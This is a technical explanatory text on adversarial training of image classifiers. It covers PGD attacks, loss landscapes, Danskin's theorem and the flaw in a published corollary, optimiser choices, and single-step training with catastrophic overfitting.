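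Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to clipping. When a pixel with a large gradient entry overshoots its limit, clipping discards the excess, and with it the information that this pixel mattered more than others. In their variant, the attacker keeps an unclipped running total and computes the next gradient on a clipped copy. Raw gradients then produced a stronger attack than signs, lowering accuracy to 42.88%. On most of the other networks they tested with a seven-step attack, the variant beat signed PGD by less than one percentage point.

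They also offer a theorem, for a network with one hidden layer and a squared loss, to explain why larger moves make stronger attacks. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on how much one step can raise the loss. This limit grows with the size of the move, but a large move may still not raise the loss at all. The experiments support the sign step better than the theorem does, and they show that it is convenient but not necessary.

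### Two examples on an interval

With a single pixel and ε = 1, δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the search is simple enough to follow by hand.

Let the loss be δ − δ². It is zero at the clean image, δ = 0, and has a single peak of 0.25 at δ = 0.5. The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM moves up by the full budget to δ = 1, where the loss is again zero. PGD with a step of 0.25, also started from 0, moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5. The slope there is zero, so it stops at the maximum.

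That start was lucky. From δ = 0.1, the same search goes to 0.35, then to 0.6, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between those two points forever. Signed steps don't shrink near the peak, so the search ends up stepping back and forth across it, at a distance of at most α. The loss is 0.24 at 0.6 and about 0.23 at 0.35, both close to the maximum, and a smaller step would get closer.

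Now let the loss be δ² + 0.2δ. It is lowest at δ = −0.1 and rises in both directions, to 0.8 at δ = −1 and 1.2 at δ = 1. Each end of the interval is a local maximum, because no small allowed move from it raises the loss. A search that starts to the left of −0.1 ends at δ = −1, and one that starts to the right ends at δ = 1, where the loss is higher. More steps don't help a search that has reached δ = −1, because each step leads out of the interval and the projection brings it back.

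The stretch to the left of −0.1 covers 0.9 of the interval's length of 2, so one uniform random start misses the better maximum 45% of the time. Five independent starts all miss it with probability 0.45⁵, or about 2%.

A search from the clean image δ = 0 would have found 1.2 straight away in this example. But a fixed start gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is bad. If the loss were δ², the slope at the clean image would be zero, and neither FGSM nor the basic iterative method would move, although the loss is 1 at both ends, δ = ±1. A random start avoids this with probability one.

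### Choosing the number of steps, the step size and the restarts

A pixel can move at most the number of steps times the step size, so it can cross the whole ball only if this reach is at least the ball's width, 2ε. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01, which gives a reach of 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide. For CIFAR-10, on the scale from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of 2, which gives a reach of 14 in a ball 16 wide. In both cases the reach is too short to cross the whole ball. If a pixel starts at a uniformly random point in its interval and its gradient entry never changes sign, it reaches the edge with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, on MNIST and 14/16, or seven eighths, on CIFAR-10.

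For a fixed total distance that the search can travel, smaller steps let it follow a curved loss more closely. The MNIST step is 1/60 of the width of the ball, and the CIFAR-10 step is 1/8. A step of 2ε moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient entry to one of its limits, so the search can then visit only the corners of the ball. It would never get near the peak in the δ − δ² example.

Every step costs one pass forward through the network and one pass back, so the price of an attack is the number of steps times the number of runs. The MIT group's tests on their PGD-trained MNIST network show what the extra computation buys:

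| Steps per run | Runs | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

With fifty times as much computation, the attack found errors on another 3.9% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered the accuracy of the larger PGD-trained network from 50.0% to 45.8%. The authors report that other settings made no significant further difference. The network had been trained against the 7-step attack, which missed errors on about four in every hundred test images that the 20-step attack found.

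The right number of steps also differs between images. Liang and colleagues ran a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size on 88 images from CIFAR-10, with a limit of 500 steps, and on 85 from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 1,000. They recorded the step at which it found the highest loss for each image. That step varied widely and often came well after the default limit that testers use, and even 1,000 steps may have been too few for some images. A late rise in the loss doesn't always change the predicted label, so their result is stronger evidence about losses than about error counts. PGD's output doesn't show whether it stopped too soon, so the best a user can do is increase the steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling.

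The MIT group used no restarts during training. The same image comes up many times in training and gets a new random start each time, so restarting within a single update would add computation without much benefit.

### The loss around an image

In the example with two maxima, a run that ended at the lower one reached only two thirds of the best loss. If the loss around a real image looked like that, or worse, one run per training image would be a poor attack. Mądry and colleagues therefore examined how much the starting point matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

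"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the loss during 20 runs of PGD from random points around the same image, and repeats this for several images. In every run, the loss rose and then levelled off after a small number of steps. The curves lay close together, especially on CIFAR-10, and levelled off at much lower values on PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones.

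"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers.

The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two points picked at random from the ball. For MNIST, that expected distance is about 6.9 in the ℓ2 norm, ignoring the valid pixel range, while the largest possible change to an image within the ball has an ℓ2 norm of 8.4. The angles between the final changes were close to 90°, as they are for unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. So there are many maxima, far apart, with nearly the same loss.

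Along the straight line between two maxima, the network's loss was highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. The toy loss δ² + 0.2δ also dips between its two maxima, but it falls to its lowest value there, whereas the network's loss stayed considerably higher along the entire line than at a random point in the ball. The maxima seem to be high points on a broad ridge rather than isolated peaks.

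Some of the changes PGD found even pointed against the gradient at the clean image, meaning their inner product with it was negative. With larger budgets, the final changes were less related to that gradient. FGSM can't find such changes because it uses only the gradient at the clean image. The group also tracked the loss from five CIFAR-10 images towards their FGSM and PGD versions. The loss sometimes rose faster at first in the FGSM direction, but at the edge of the ball it was always higher in the PGD direction.

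These experiments give good reason to think that a single run of PGD does about as well as many for a typical image. The numbers of runs and images limit what else they show. If a better maximum had attracted as few as 3 in 100,000 random starts, the 100,000 runs would have found it with a probability of about 95%. But nine times out of ten, they would miss a maximum that attracts one start in a million, and a region can easily be that small in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. The small number of images is the greater limitation. Even if the group had picked the five images from a dataset at random, getting the same result for all five would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a different result for up to 45% of all images.

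Runs that end with similar losses can still differ in whether they find a misclassification. Suppose all runs for an image end with a loss between 0.6 and 0.8. An error is impossible below ln 2, about 0.69, so one run may end in a misclassification while another does not. The MNIST table provides evidence that this happens. With 40 steps per run, going from one run to twenty found errors on another 2.8% of the images.

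These runs also all used PGD, so they would all fail in the same cases. On a defensively distilled network, for example, the gradients nearly vanish, so PGD would hardly move from any starting point. Its final losses would cluster tightly near zero even though there were adversarial examples nearby. A narrow cluster could therefore mean either that PGD found the maximum or that its gradients were useless.

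The authors concede that the experiment doesn't rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss. They argue only that gradient-based methods would have trouble finding them. In his talk, Mądry calls it a "key caveat" that they had checked the reliability of their attacks only from the first-order perspective. Their conjecture that PGD can represent all first-order attacks rests largely on these runs.

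### What theory can prove about the search

In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified case that PGD gets close to a local maximum in reasonable time, which Mądry and colleagues had not proved. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and random weights, as at the start of training. The loss is the squared error, the perturbation set is a small ℓ2 ball, and the attacker takes unsigned gradient steps of size η from a random start. With high probability, the search comes close to a local maximum on the surface of the ball. The number of steps it needs grows at most like 1/η², and its final distance from the maximum is at most of the order of √η. Halving the step size therefore quadruples the bound on the number of steps and divides the bound on the distance by about 1.4. If the steps shrink at a suitable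 rate once the search is close, it converges to the maximum itself, without the hopping seen on the interval.

The proof first shows that the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so each step raises the loss by at least a fixed amount and the search soon reaches the surface. There the projection cancels the outward part of each step, and the rest moves the point along the surface. The search can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that every such point is a local maximum or a local minimum, so the search cannot stall at a saddle point. Because the ball is small, the gradient points in nearly the same direction everywhere in it, which keeps a search with a random start from drifting close to a minimum.

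They also show that when ε is below a certain threshold, there is only one local maximum on the surface, so PGD finds the global one. This result is the closest thing to a guarantee for the inner problem of a neural network, but it applies only where the problem is easy. If the gradient barely changes direction within the ball, the loss is almost linear there, and one well-chosen step would get nearly as close to the maximum as many steps would.

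The other conditions are also far from practice. The hidden layer must have at least on the order of d^(5/2) units, where d is the number of pixels, which for MNIST is about 17 million, up to an unspecified constant. The network's prediction must also stay wrong by some minimum amount throughout the ball, which is a reasonable assumption for random weights but false for a network that has learned its task.

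Deng and colleagues studied how the search changes during training, using a convolutional network on MNIST. They started it from low points of the loss and measured how quickly it escaped. It escaped easily after a few epochs, or passes through the training data, but took much longer after many epochs, especially when the pixel values covered a wide range. They expect slower searches late in training because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. This explanation applies to their unsigned steps, but less clearly to signed steps, whose length does not depend on the gradient's size.

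Tsiligkaridis and Roberts approach the search from another side and ask how much the gradient's signs change along the way. Their theory is for a relative of PGD, the Frank-Wolfe attack. At each step, the attacker works out which corner of the ball FGSM would choose from the current point, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\big)$$

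The fraction γₖ lies between 0 and 1, so the search never leaves the ball and needs no projection. The final change is a weighted average of all the corners chosen during the search, and its Euclidean length depends on how similar they are. If they are all the same corner, the length is ε√d, the largest possible in the ball, and the attack produces the same change as FGSM. If the final change is an equal average of two corners that differ in half the pixels, the changes to those pixels cancel and the length drops to 71% of the maximum.

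The paper proves the exact relation between length and sign changes. It follows that when the final change is nearly as long as possible, the later steps can't have moved it far, so extra steps are mostly wasted. In 20-step attacks on three network designs, using CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the final change had nearly the maximum length against PGD-trained networks and was clearly shorter against ordinary ones. By this measure, PGD training has made the loss closer to linear around the images.

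The theorem does not hold for PGD, where a large enough step drives pixels to their limits whether or not the signs agree. But the MIT group's CIFAR-10 results are consistent with the same pattern. Their larger network, trained in the ordinary way, had 32.7% accuracy against FGSM and 3.5% against 20 steps of PGD. After PGD training, it had 56.1% and 45.8%. The single step came much closer to matching the full search, though it still fooled fewer images, by about one in ten of those tested.

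## Updating the weights at the worst-case input

Once PGD has returned an altered image, the trainer has to change the weights so that the robust loss falls. For a single image that loss is

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

and ρ(θ) is its average over the data. Backpropagation can differentiate L at a fixed input, but φ contains a maximum, and when the weights change, the worst δ usually changes with them. So it isn't obvious what the gradient of φ is, or whether it needs an extra term for the movement of δ.

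### Danskin's theorem

No extra term is necessary, by a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Suppose the weights move in some direction h. To find how fast the maximum changes, hold each of the currently worst inputs fixed, work out how fast the loss at that input changes, and take the largest of these rates. If S\*(θ) is the set of all changes δ that attain the maximum, then

$$\varphi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

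The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, as the ℓ∞ ball is, and the gradient of L with respect to the weights to exist everywhere and vary continuously with θ and δ. If there is only one worst change δ\*, the maximum on the right disappears and φ has an ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

After a weight step of size t, the attacker can raise the loss further by searching for δ again. This extra increase shrinks faster than t as t approaches zero, so the movement of δ does not affect the rate at which the worst-case loss changes.

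The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and input (0.6, 0.2) provides a check. At ε = 0.1, its worst input is (0.5, 0.3). Near these weights, the worst-case margin m − ε‖w‖₁ equals 0.5w₁ + 0.3w₂, so its gradient is (0.5, 0.3). Holding the worst input fixed and differentiating w·(0.5, 0.3) gives the same gradient.

Mądry and colleagues drew a simple rule from the theorem. Find the worst input, then treat it as an ordinary training example:

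$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

Each update averages this gradient over a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training images, so the method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on altered images. The update rule is correct when each image has a single worst-case input.

### The slip in the corollary

Let h = ∇θL(θ, x + δ̄, y), where δ̄ is any maximiser, even if there are others. According to Corollary A.2 of the paper, if h is not zero, then −h is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the robust loss.

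The proof puts h into Danskin's formula. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the largest rate is at least the rate at δ̄:

$$\varphi'(\theta;h) \;\ge\; h\cdot h = \|h\|_2^2 > 0$$

So the robust loss rises along h, and the proof concludes that it falls along −h. That inference is valid for a smooth function, where reversing the direction reverses the sign of the rate. It fails for a maximum of several functions, which can rise both ways, as |x| does at zero. The formula for the opposite direction is

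$$\varphi'(\theta;-h) = -\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

This is negative only if h has a positive inner product with the weight gradient at every worst input, and the proof does not ensure that.

Suppose that two inputs tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1), and that each loss is linear in the weights. For any t > 0, a step of −t(1, 1) lowers the first loss by 2t but raises the second by t, so the maximum rises by t. A step of −t(−2, 1) also raises the maximum by t, because it lowers the second loss by 5t but raises the first by t. But the shortest vector on the line segment between the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step of −t(0, 1) lowers both losses by t.

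*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary five years after the MIT paper appeared at ICLR. Lecture slides by Cevher, one of the co-authors, use the xδ game from the discussion of saddle points. If the attacker returns δ = 1 at x = 0, the rule moves x to −t, and the robust loss |x| rises from 0 to t. The case with gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1) is more convincing, because in the xδ game x = 0 is already the minimum and no descent direction exists there.

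A real classifier can have the same problem. One example uses the weights (5/3, 0) from the discussion of regularisation, with the input (0.6, 0.2), ε = 0.4 and no limits on pixel values. Because the second weight is zero, the second pixel has no effect, and every input (0.2, v) with v between −0.2 and 0.6 is a worst case. If the attack returns v = 0.6, the rule moves the weights along (0.2, 0.6). The second weight is now positive, so the attacker lowers the second pixel to −0.2. A step of t(0.2, 0.6) therefore lowers the worst-case margin by 0.08t and raises the robust loss. A step of t(0.2, 0), which leaves the second weight at zero, would have raised the margin by 0.04t.

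### How much harm the slip does

Randomly chosen weights will almost never produce an exact tie, because the weights at which φ has no gradient form a set of measure zero. But the MIT group found many near-ties, which are distant maxima with nearly equal losses, and Cevher's slides also report them. These near-ties help with the inner problem but cause difficulty for the outer problem, because the simple rule relies on there being one worst input.

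Suppose the second loss in the example starts 0.01 below the first. A small enough step against (1, 1) then lowers the maximum of the two. The second loss overtakes the first at t = 0.0033, and the maximum is back at its starting value at t = 0.01. At t = 0.1, it is 0.09 higher than at the start. When the losses are nearly tied, whether a step lowers the maximum therefore depends on the learning rate.

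Even so, a rule that sometimes raises the robust loss can still lower it over several steps. Return to the exact tie and suppose that the attack always finds whichever input is currently worse:

| Step | Gradient used | First loss, change since the start | Second loss, change since the start | Robust loss, change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −2t | +t | +t |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | −t | −4t | −t |
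| 3 | (1, 1) | −3t | −3t | −3t |

The weights zigzag, but after three steps they are exactly where three steps against (0, 1) would have put them. If the attack had returned the first input every time, the second loss would have risen by 3t, so the rule depends on the attack switching to another input when that input's loss becomes higher.

If the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, the slope of a plane that touches the graph of φ and lies nowhere above it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this result for a Gaussian model, after rewriting the model's parameters to make the robust problem convex. A sufficiently small step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the minimum, even if it raises the loss. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so this doesn't prove that PGD training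 works. It does show that the error in the corollary undermines the claim of steady descent but not the method itself.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Read correctly, the theorem also gives the best descent direction, −v, where v is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the weight gradients at the worst inputs. Every gradient g in this set satisfies v·g ≥ ‖v‖², so a small step of −tv lowers the loss at each worst input at a rate of at least ‖v‖². If v is zero, no descent direction exists.

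Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Since nobody can list all the worst inputs, DDi runs the attack repeatedly to collect several, computes a weight gradient for each, and finds the shortest weighted average of those gradients. Each update therefore requires several attacks and gradients, while PGD training requires one of each.

They report that DDi finds better directions than PGD training on a synthetic problem. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose more steeply early in training and training was more stable, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the current mini-batch. Most image classifiers of the time used batch normalisation together with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. PGD training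 still performed better on those networks, and they write in the abstract that "current theory is unable to explain this". Part of the difficulty is that, with batch normalisation, the loss on one image during training depends on the other images in the mini-batch, so the problem no longer splits into a separate maximum for each image. That is one reason the theory doesn't apply, but it doesn't explain why the less principled method performs better.

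DDi also scales its step to a fixed length, which caused problems when Raina, Tan, Cevher and colleagues tried an adapted version on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They tested models on film reviews using Textfooler, an attack that swaps words. Accuracy under attack was 17.8% for an ordinarily trained model, 19.9% for a PGD-trained one and 56.5% for the DDi model. But the DDi model gave almost every answer with nearly 100% confidence, even on altered texts. When the researchers added only the gradient scaling to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, accuracy under the same attack was 47.2%. Most of the gain disappeared once the attacker rescaled the logits to undo the overconfidence.

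Defensive distillation failed in the same way. A likely cause is that an ordinary gradient shrinks as the loss shrinks, while a step of fixed length keeps increasing the logits. Anyone who tests DDi should therefore check the model's confidence first. The CIFAR-10 gains may still be real, since the text experiments used different networks and attacks. The shortest-vector direction does not require a fixed step length.

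### Kinks and imperfect maxima

Danskin's theorem assumes a continuous gradient, but the slope of ReLU jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that the problematic points have measure zero, so they will never come up in training. That holds for random points, but a maximum can sit on a kink for a whole range of weights. Let the weight θ and the change δ both lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be −|δ − θ|, which two ReLU units can produce. The worst change is always δ = θ, exactly on the kink, so the robust loss is zero for every θ and its true gradient is zero. But if the attack stops slightly to one side of the kink, backpropagation returns a gradient of +1 or −1, and the trainer takes a full step that cannot lower the robust loss. The example is contrived, and since PGD training did better than DDi on ReLU networks, there is little sign that such points do much harm in practice.

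The imperfect search is the more serious gap, because PGD returns local maxima or points on the way to one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore "does not strictly apply", but says that training still works well in practice. Liang and colleagues, however, warn that the weight update can be misleading when the attack falls well short of the maximum, and note that people routinely stop the attack early.

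If PGD stops at a local maximum, the MIT paper's argument uses a smaller set S′ inside S in which that point is the global maximum. Danskin's theorem then applies to S′, and the weight update lowers the robust loss for an attacker who has to stay in S′.

This argument proves very little, because the trainer knows S′ only after the attack has finished and gets a different one at every update, so no single quantity has to fall from one update to the next. A lower maximum over S′ also gives no information about the loss on the rest of S. In the two-gradient example, S′ could contain just the first input, whose loss falls by 2t while the maximum over S rises by t. If S′ can be a single point, the argument shows only that a gradient step at an input lowers the loss at that input, which is true of any input, including the clean image or one with random noise.

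It is also true of FGSM images, but the paper's experiments show that it guarantees little. The wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against seven steps of PGD. So the argument cannot explain why some attacks are good for training and others are bad.

Mądry and colleagues plot the loss on PGD examples during training, and it falls steadily on both datasets. This shows that the weight updates reduce the loss that PGD finds. The argument that the true maximum also falls depends on testing the trained network with other attacks.

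### What is proved about convergence

Theorists have closed some of these gaps by simplifying the problem. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao et al., 2019) proves that training a sufficiently wide network brings the loss at the attack's outputs close to the best achievable robust loss, which is near zero. But the guarantee covers only the loss at inputs found by the training attack, so it would hold even for a weak attack. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2019) allows for an inexact attack, and its bound on the final gradient includes an error term that grows with the inaccuracy of the inner solution. It assumes that the loss has a single, curved peak around each image, which is hard to reconcile with the many separate maxima that the MIT group found.

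Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* covers the attack and the weight updates together, for networks with one hidden layer. It changes the attacker's loss by reflecting it about the origin. If m is the margin in a two-class problem, the attacker maximises −log(1 + eᵐ) instead of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Both losses rise as the margin falls, so the worst input is the same. But at a margin of 10, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the margin is about 0.00005 in size, while that of the reflected loss is nearly 1, so the attack doesn't stall on a confident network. The reflected loss also never exceeds the error count, so the attacker maximises a lower bound on the errors rather than an upper bound. Mianjy and Arora bound the number of iterations the whole training procedure needs, for any width and any initial weights. Their bound assumes that a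 linear classifier can separate the data, and image data such as CIFAR-10 are far from linearly separable.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove a negative result for an even simpler model, a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features. When the attacker and defender take turns, each playing a best response to the other's last move, the process may never converge, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. In PGD training, the defender takes one small step per attack instead of optimising fully against it, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

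*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026 preprint) gives the most exact description of the dynamics so far. It studies models that depend on the input only through one weighted sum, such as linear and logistic regression. The data come from one or two Gaussian clusters, each SGD update uses a new data point, and the attacker solves the inner problem exactly. As the number of input dimensions grows, the random path of the robust loss converges to a deterministic curve, which Sabelli computes from a system of differential equations. The analysis stops if training reaches weights where Danskin's theorem doesn't apply.

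For least squares on a single cluster, he shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimum. Ordinary least squares without noise does have such a rate, and the worst-case loss shows why the two differ. If r is the prediction error on the clean input, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε raises the loss from r²/2 to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2$$

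With an attacker, the learning rate has to shrink because each data point still has an error of at least ε‖w‖₂ and keeps changing the weights. Without one, every error is zero at the solution, so the updates shrink to zero on their own. Sabelli also shows that the loss evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in least squares with a penalty on large weights, where the penalty's strength changes during training. When training converges, it reaches the solution of a least-squares problem with a fixed penalty of this kind. The link between robustness and regularisation therefore applies during training as well as at the final solution.

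### Which optimiser takes the step

Danskin's theorem gives a gradient, and an optimiser uses it to update the weights. The usual choice is SGD with momentum, which steps along a running total of recent gradients. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) questioned this choice in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*. They measured the size and variance of the weight gradients over 100 epochs, on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house numbers, and found both clearly higher in PGD training than in ordinary training. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 75, both quantities dropped in ordinary training, as expected near a minimum, but in PGD training the gradients grew and their variance rose sharply.

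Their remedy, ENGM, caps the length of each image's gradient at a constant α before averaging, which limits the variance to 4α². They report consistent gains in robust accuracy over momentum SGD. The exact version needs a separate backward pass for every image and took 5.06 seconds per update, compared with 0.60 for SGD. But they found that images with a large gradient with respect to the pixels also tend to have a large one with respect to the weights. Estimating the length of the weight gradient from that of the pixel gradient cut the time to between 0.75 and 0.83 seconds. The cap gives less weight to the images with the largest gradients, so the average is no longer the gradient of the robust loss.

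*The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues on theoretical grounds for matching the optimiser to the perturbation set. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack, robustness depends on the margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights, as the earlier example showed, but plain gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the Euclidean norm. For linear models, the paper instead proposes steepest descent under the dual norm, here ℓ1, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry at each step.

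Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that has since become popular for training large models, applies a different geometry. It treats the update for each layer as a matrix and replaces it with the nearest matrix whose singular values are all one. So it evens out the update across directions, rather as the signed step in PGD evens it out across pixels. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared it with SGD and AdamW, an optimiser that rescales every weight's update separately. The training attack was a ten-step version of PGD with an adaptive step size. At ε = 8/255, the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10 had these robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attack:

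| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (11 million weights) | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (48 million) | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 (193 million) | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B (86 million) | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L (303 million) | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

The clearest result is that AdamW does badly on the two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. Muon's lead over SGD on the wide convolutional networks is less convincing. SGD gets worse there as the network grows, whereas the MIT group found the reverse, which suggests that the SGD settings didn't suit the larger networks. All the convolutional networks started with a learning rate of 1.0, ten times the value that Dabouei's group used for SGD. In a pilot run on ImageNet against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, SGD reached 22.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, compared with 19.0% for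 Muon and 7.6% for AdamW. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon is competitive with SGD but not a general replacement for it.

Their theory explains less than their experiments. One theorem bounds each layer's spectral norm, the most the layer can stretch any input, by roughly the larger of its initial value and 1/λ. Here λ is the weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. With their λ of 0.0005, the bound allows a layer to stretch its input by a factor of about 2,000, and they acknowledge that it is not a tight certificate of robustness. Another theorem guarantees that the robust loss decreases at each step, up to error terms, but it assumes that this loss is smooth in the weights. The loss is not smooth where several inputs tie for worst, so the theorem doesn't cover the case in which Corollary A.2 fails.

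## Running the training and recognising when it fails

PGD finds the bad inputs and the optimiser learns from them, so a training run only has to alternate the two. For an attack of k steps, the loop is:

1. Draw a mini-batch of training images with their labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues also cropped and flipped the images at random, a common step in ordinary training.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.
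3. Keep the weights fixed and take k steps of PGD on each image.
4. Compute the loss at the altered images and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights, discard the altered images and return to line 1.

A pass is one run forward through the network and one run back. Each attack step takes one pass and the weight update takes another, so a mini-batch with k attack steps takes k + 1 passes, where ordinary training needs one. With the MIT group's settings, adversarial training takes 8 times as many passes as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (k = 7) and 41 times as many on MNIST (k = 40).

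Restarting the attack 20 times for each MNIST image, as in the group's strongest test, would have raised the number of passes to 801. Each image gets a new random start in every epoch, which serves the same purpose without extra passes. In the earlier example with two maxima on an interval, the probability that the starts in ten successive epochs would all miss the better maximum is only about 0.03%, if the loss stayed the same.

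Running time grows more slowly than the number of passes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 took 0.57 hours without an attack and 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD. The PGD run took 4.1 times as long but used eleven times as many passes. One likely reason is that attack steps don't need the gradient with respect to the weights, so they can skip part of the backward computation.

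### Training on too weak an attack

Setting k = 1 saves time, because FGSM training needs only two passes per mini-batch. But it produced the wide CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, which had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, a term from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label and then takes one fixed step, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels carries information about the label. A network can learn to predict the label from that pattern without getting better at recognising the object. PGD produces more varied changes, so the network can't predict the label from them in this way.

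Training can also curve the loss so that FGSM fails, as in the earlier toy loss δ − δ², where the single step jumps over the peak. Training on the point where FGSM lands does not lower that peak.

Both problems depend on the budget ε. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear within the ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD. The MIT group considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against in that case.

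### Free and fast training

Two later methods tried to repair the attack while keeping computation low. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels in one backward pass. Their method uses each mini-batch m times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation each time, so the perturbation builds up over m steps. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation the same as in ordinary training. The drawback is that the weights change between attack steps, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

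Wong, Rice and Kolter went back to a single step in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020). They start from a random point in the ball, take one signed step and clip the result, which again takes two passes. The random start is the only difference from FGSM training that matters here, and it was enough to give real robustness against PGD.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tests all its entries with AutoAttack. Its entry for the MIT method has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Free training reaches 86.11% and 41.47% with the same architecture, and fast training reaches 83.34% and 43.21% with a much smaller one. These differences in accuracy are small given how much less computation free and fast training need, but the figures come from successful runs.

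### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can go well for many epochs and then collapse, which Wong, Rice and Kolter called catastrophic overfitting. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a network with FGSM, its robustness against ten-step PGD peaked around epoch 15 and collapsed around epoch 23. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated such a run and saved the weights at short intervals. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM. The steep part of the fall took only 75 mini-batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

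Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. Over 100 mini-batches, it fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning the two directions had become orthogonal. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval. Once the training attack stops working, the network is effectively training on clean images.

After the collapse, the training loss does not push the weights back towards robust ones. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by 69–77%. This happens because the FGSM loss is only a lower bound on the maximum loss in the ball, and it hardly changes while that maximum rises.

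Other researchers describe the collapse in terms of the images or features involved. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links it to "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the step meant to raise the loss lowers it. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further and produces more of them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the effect to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. This resembles the older idea of label leaking. All these accounts are compatible with Pan's measurements.

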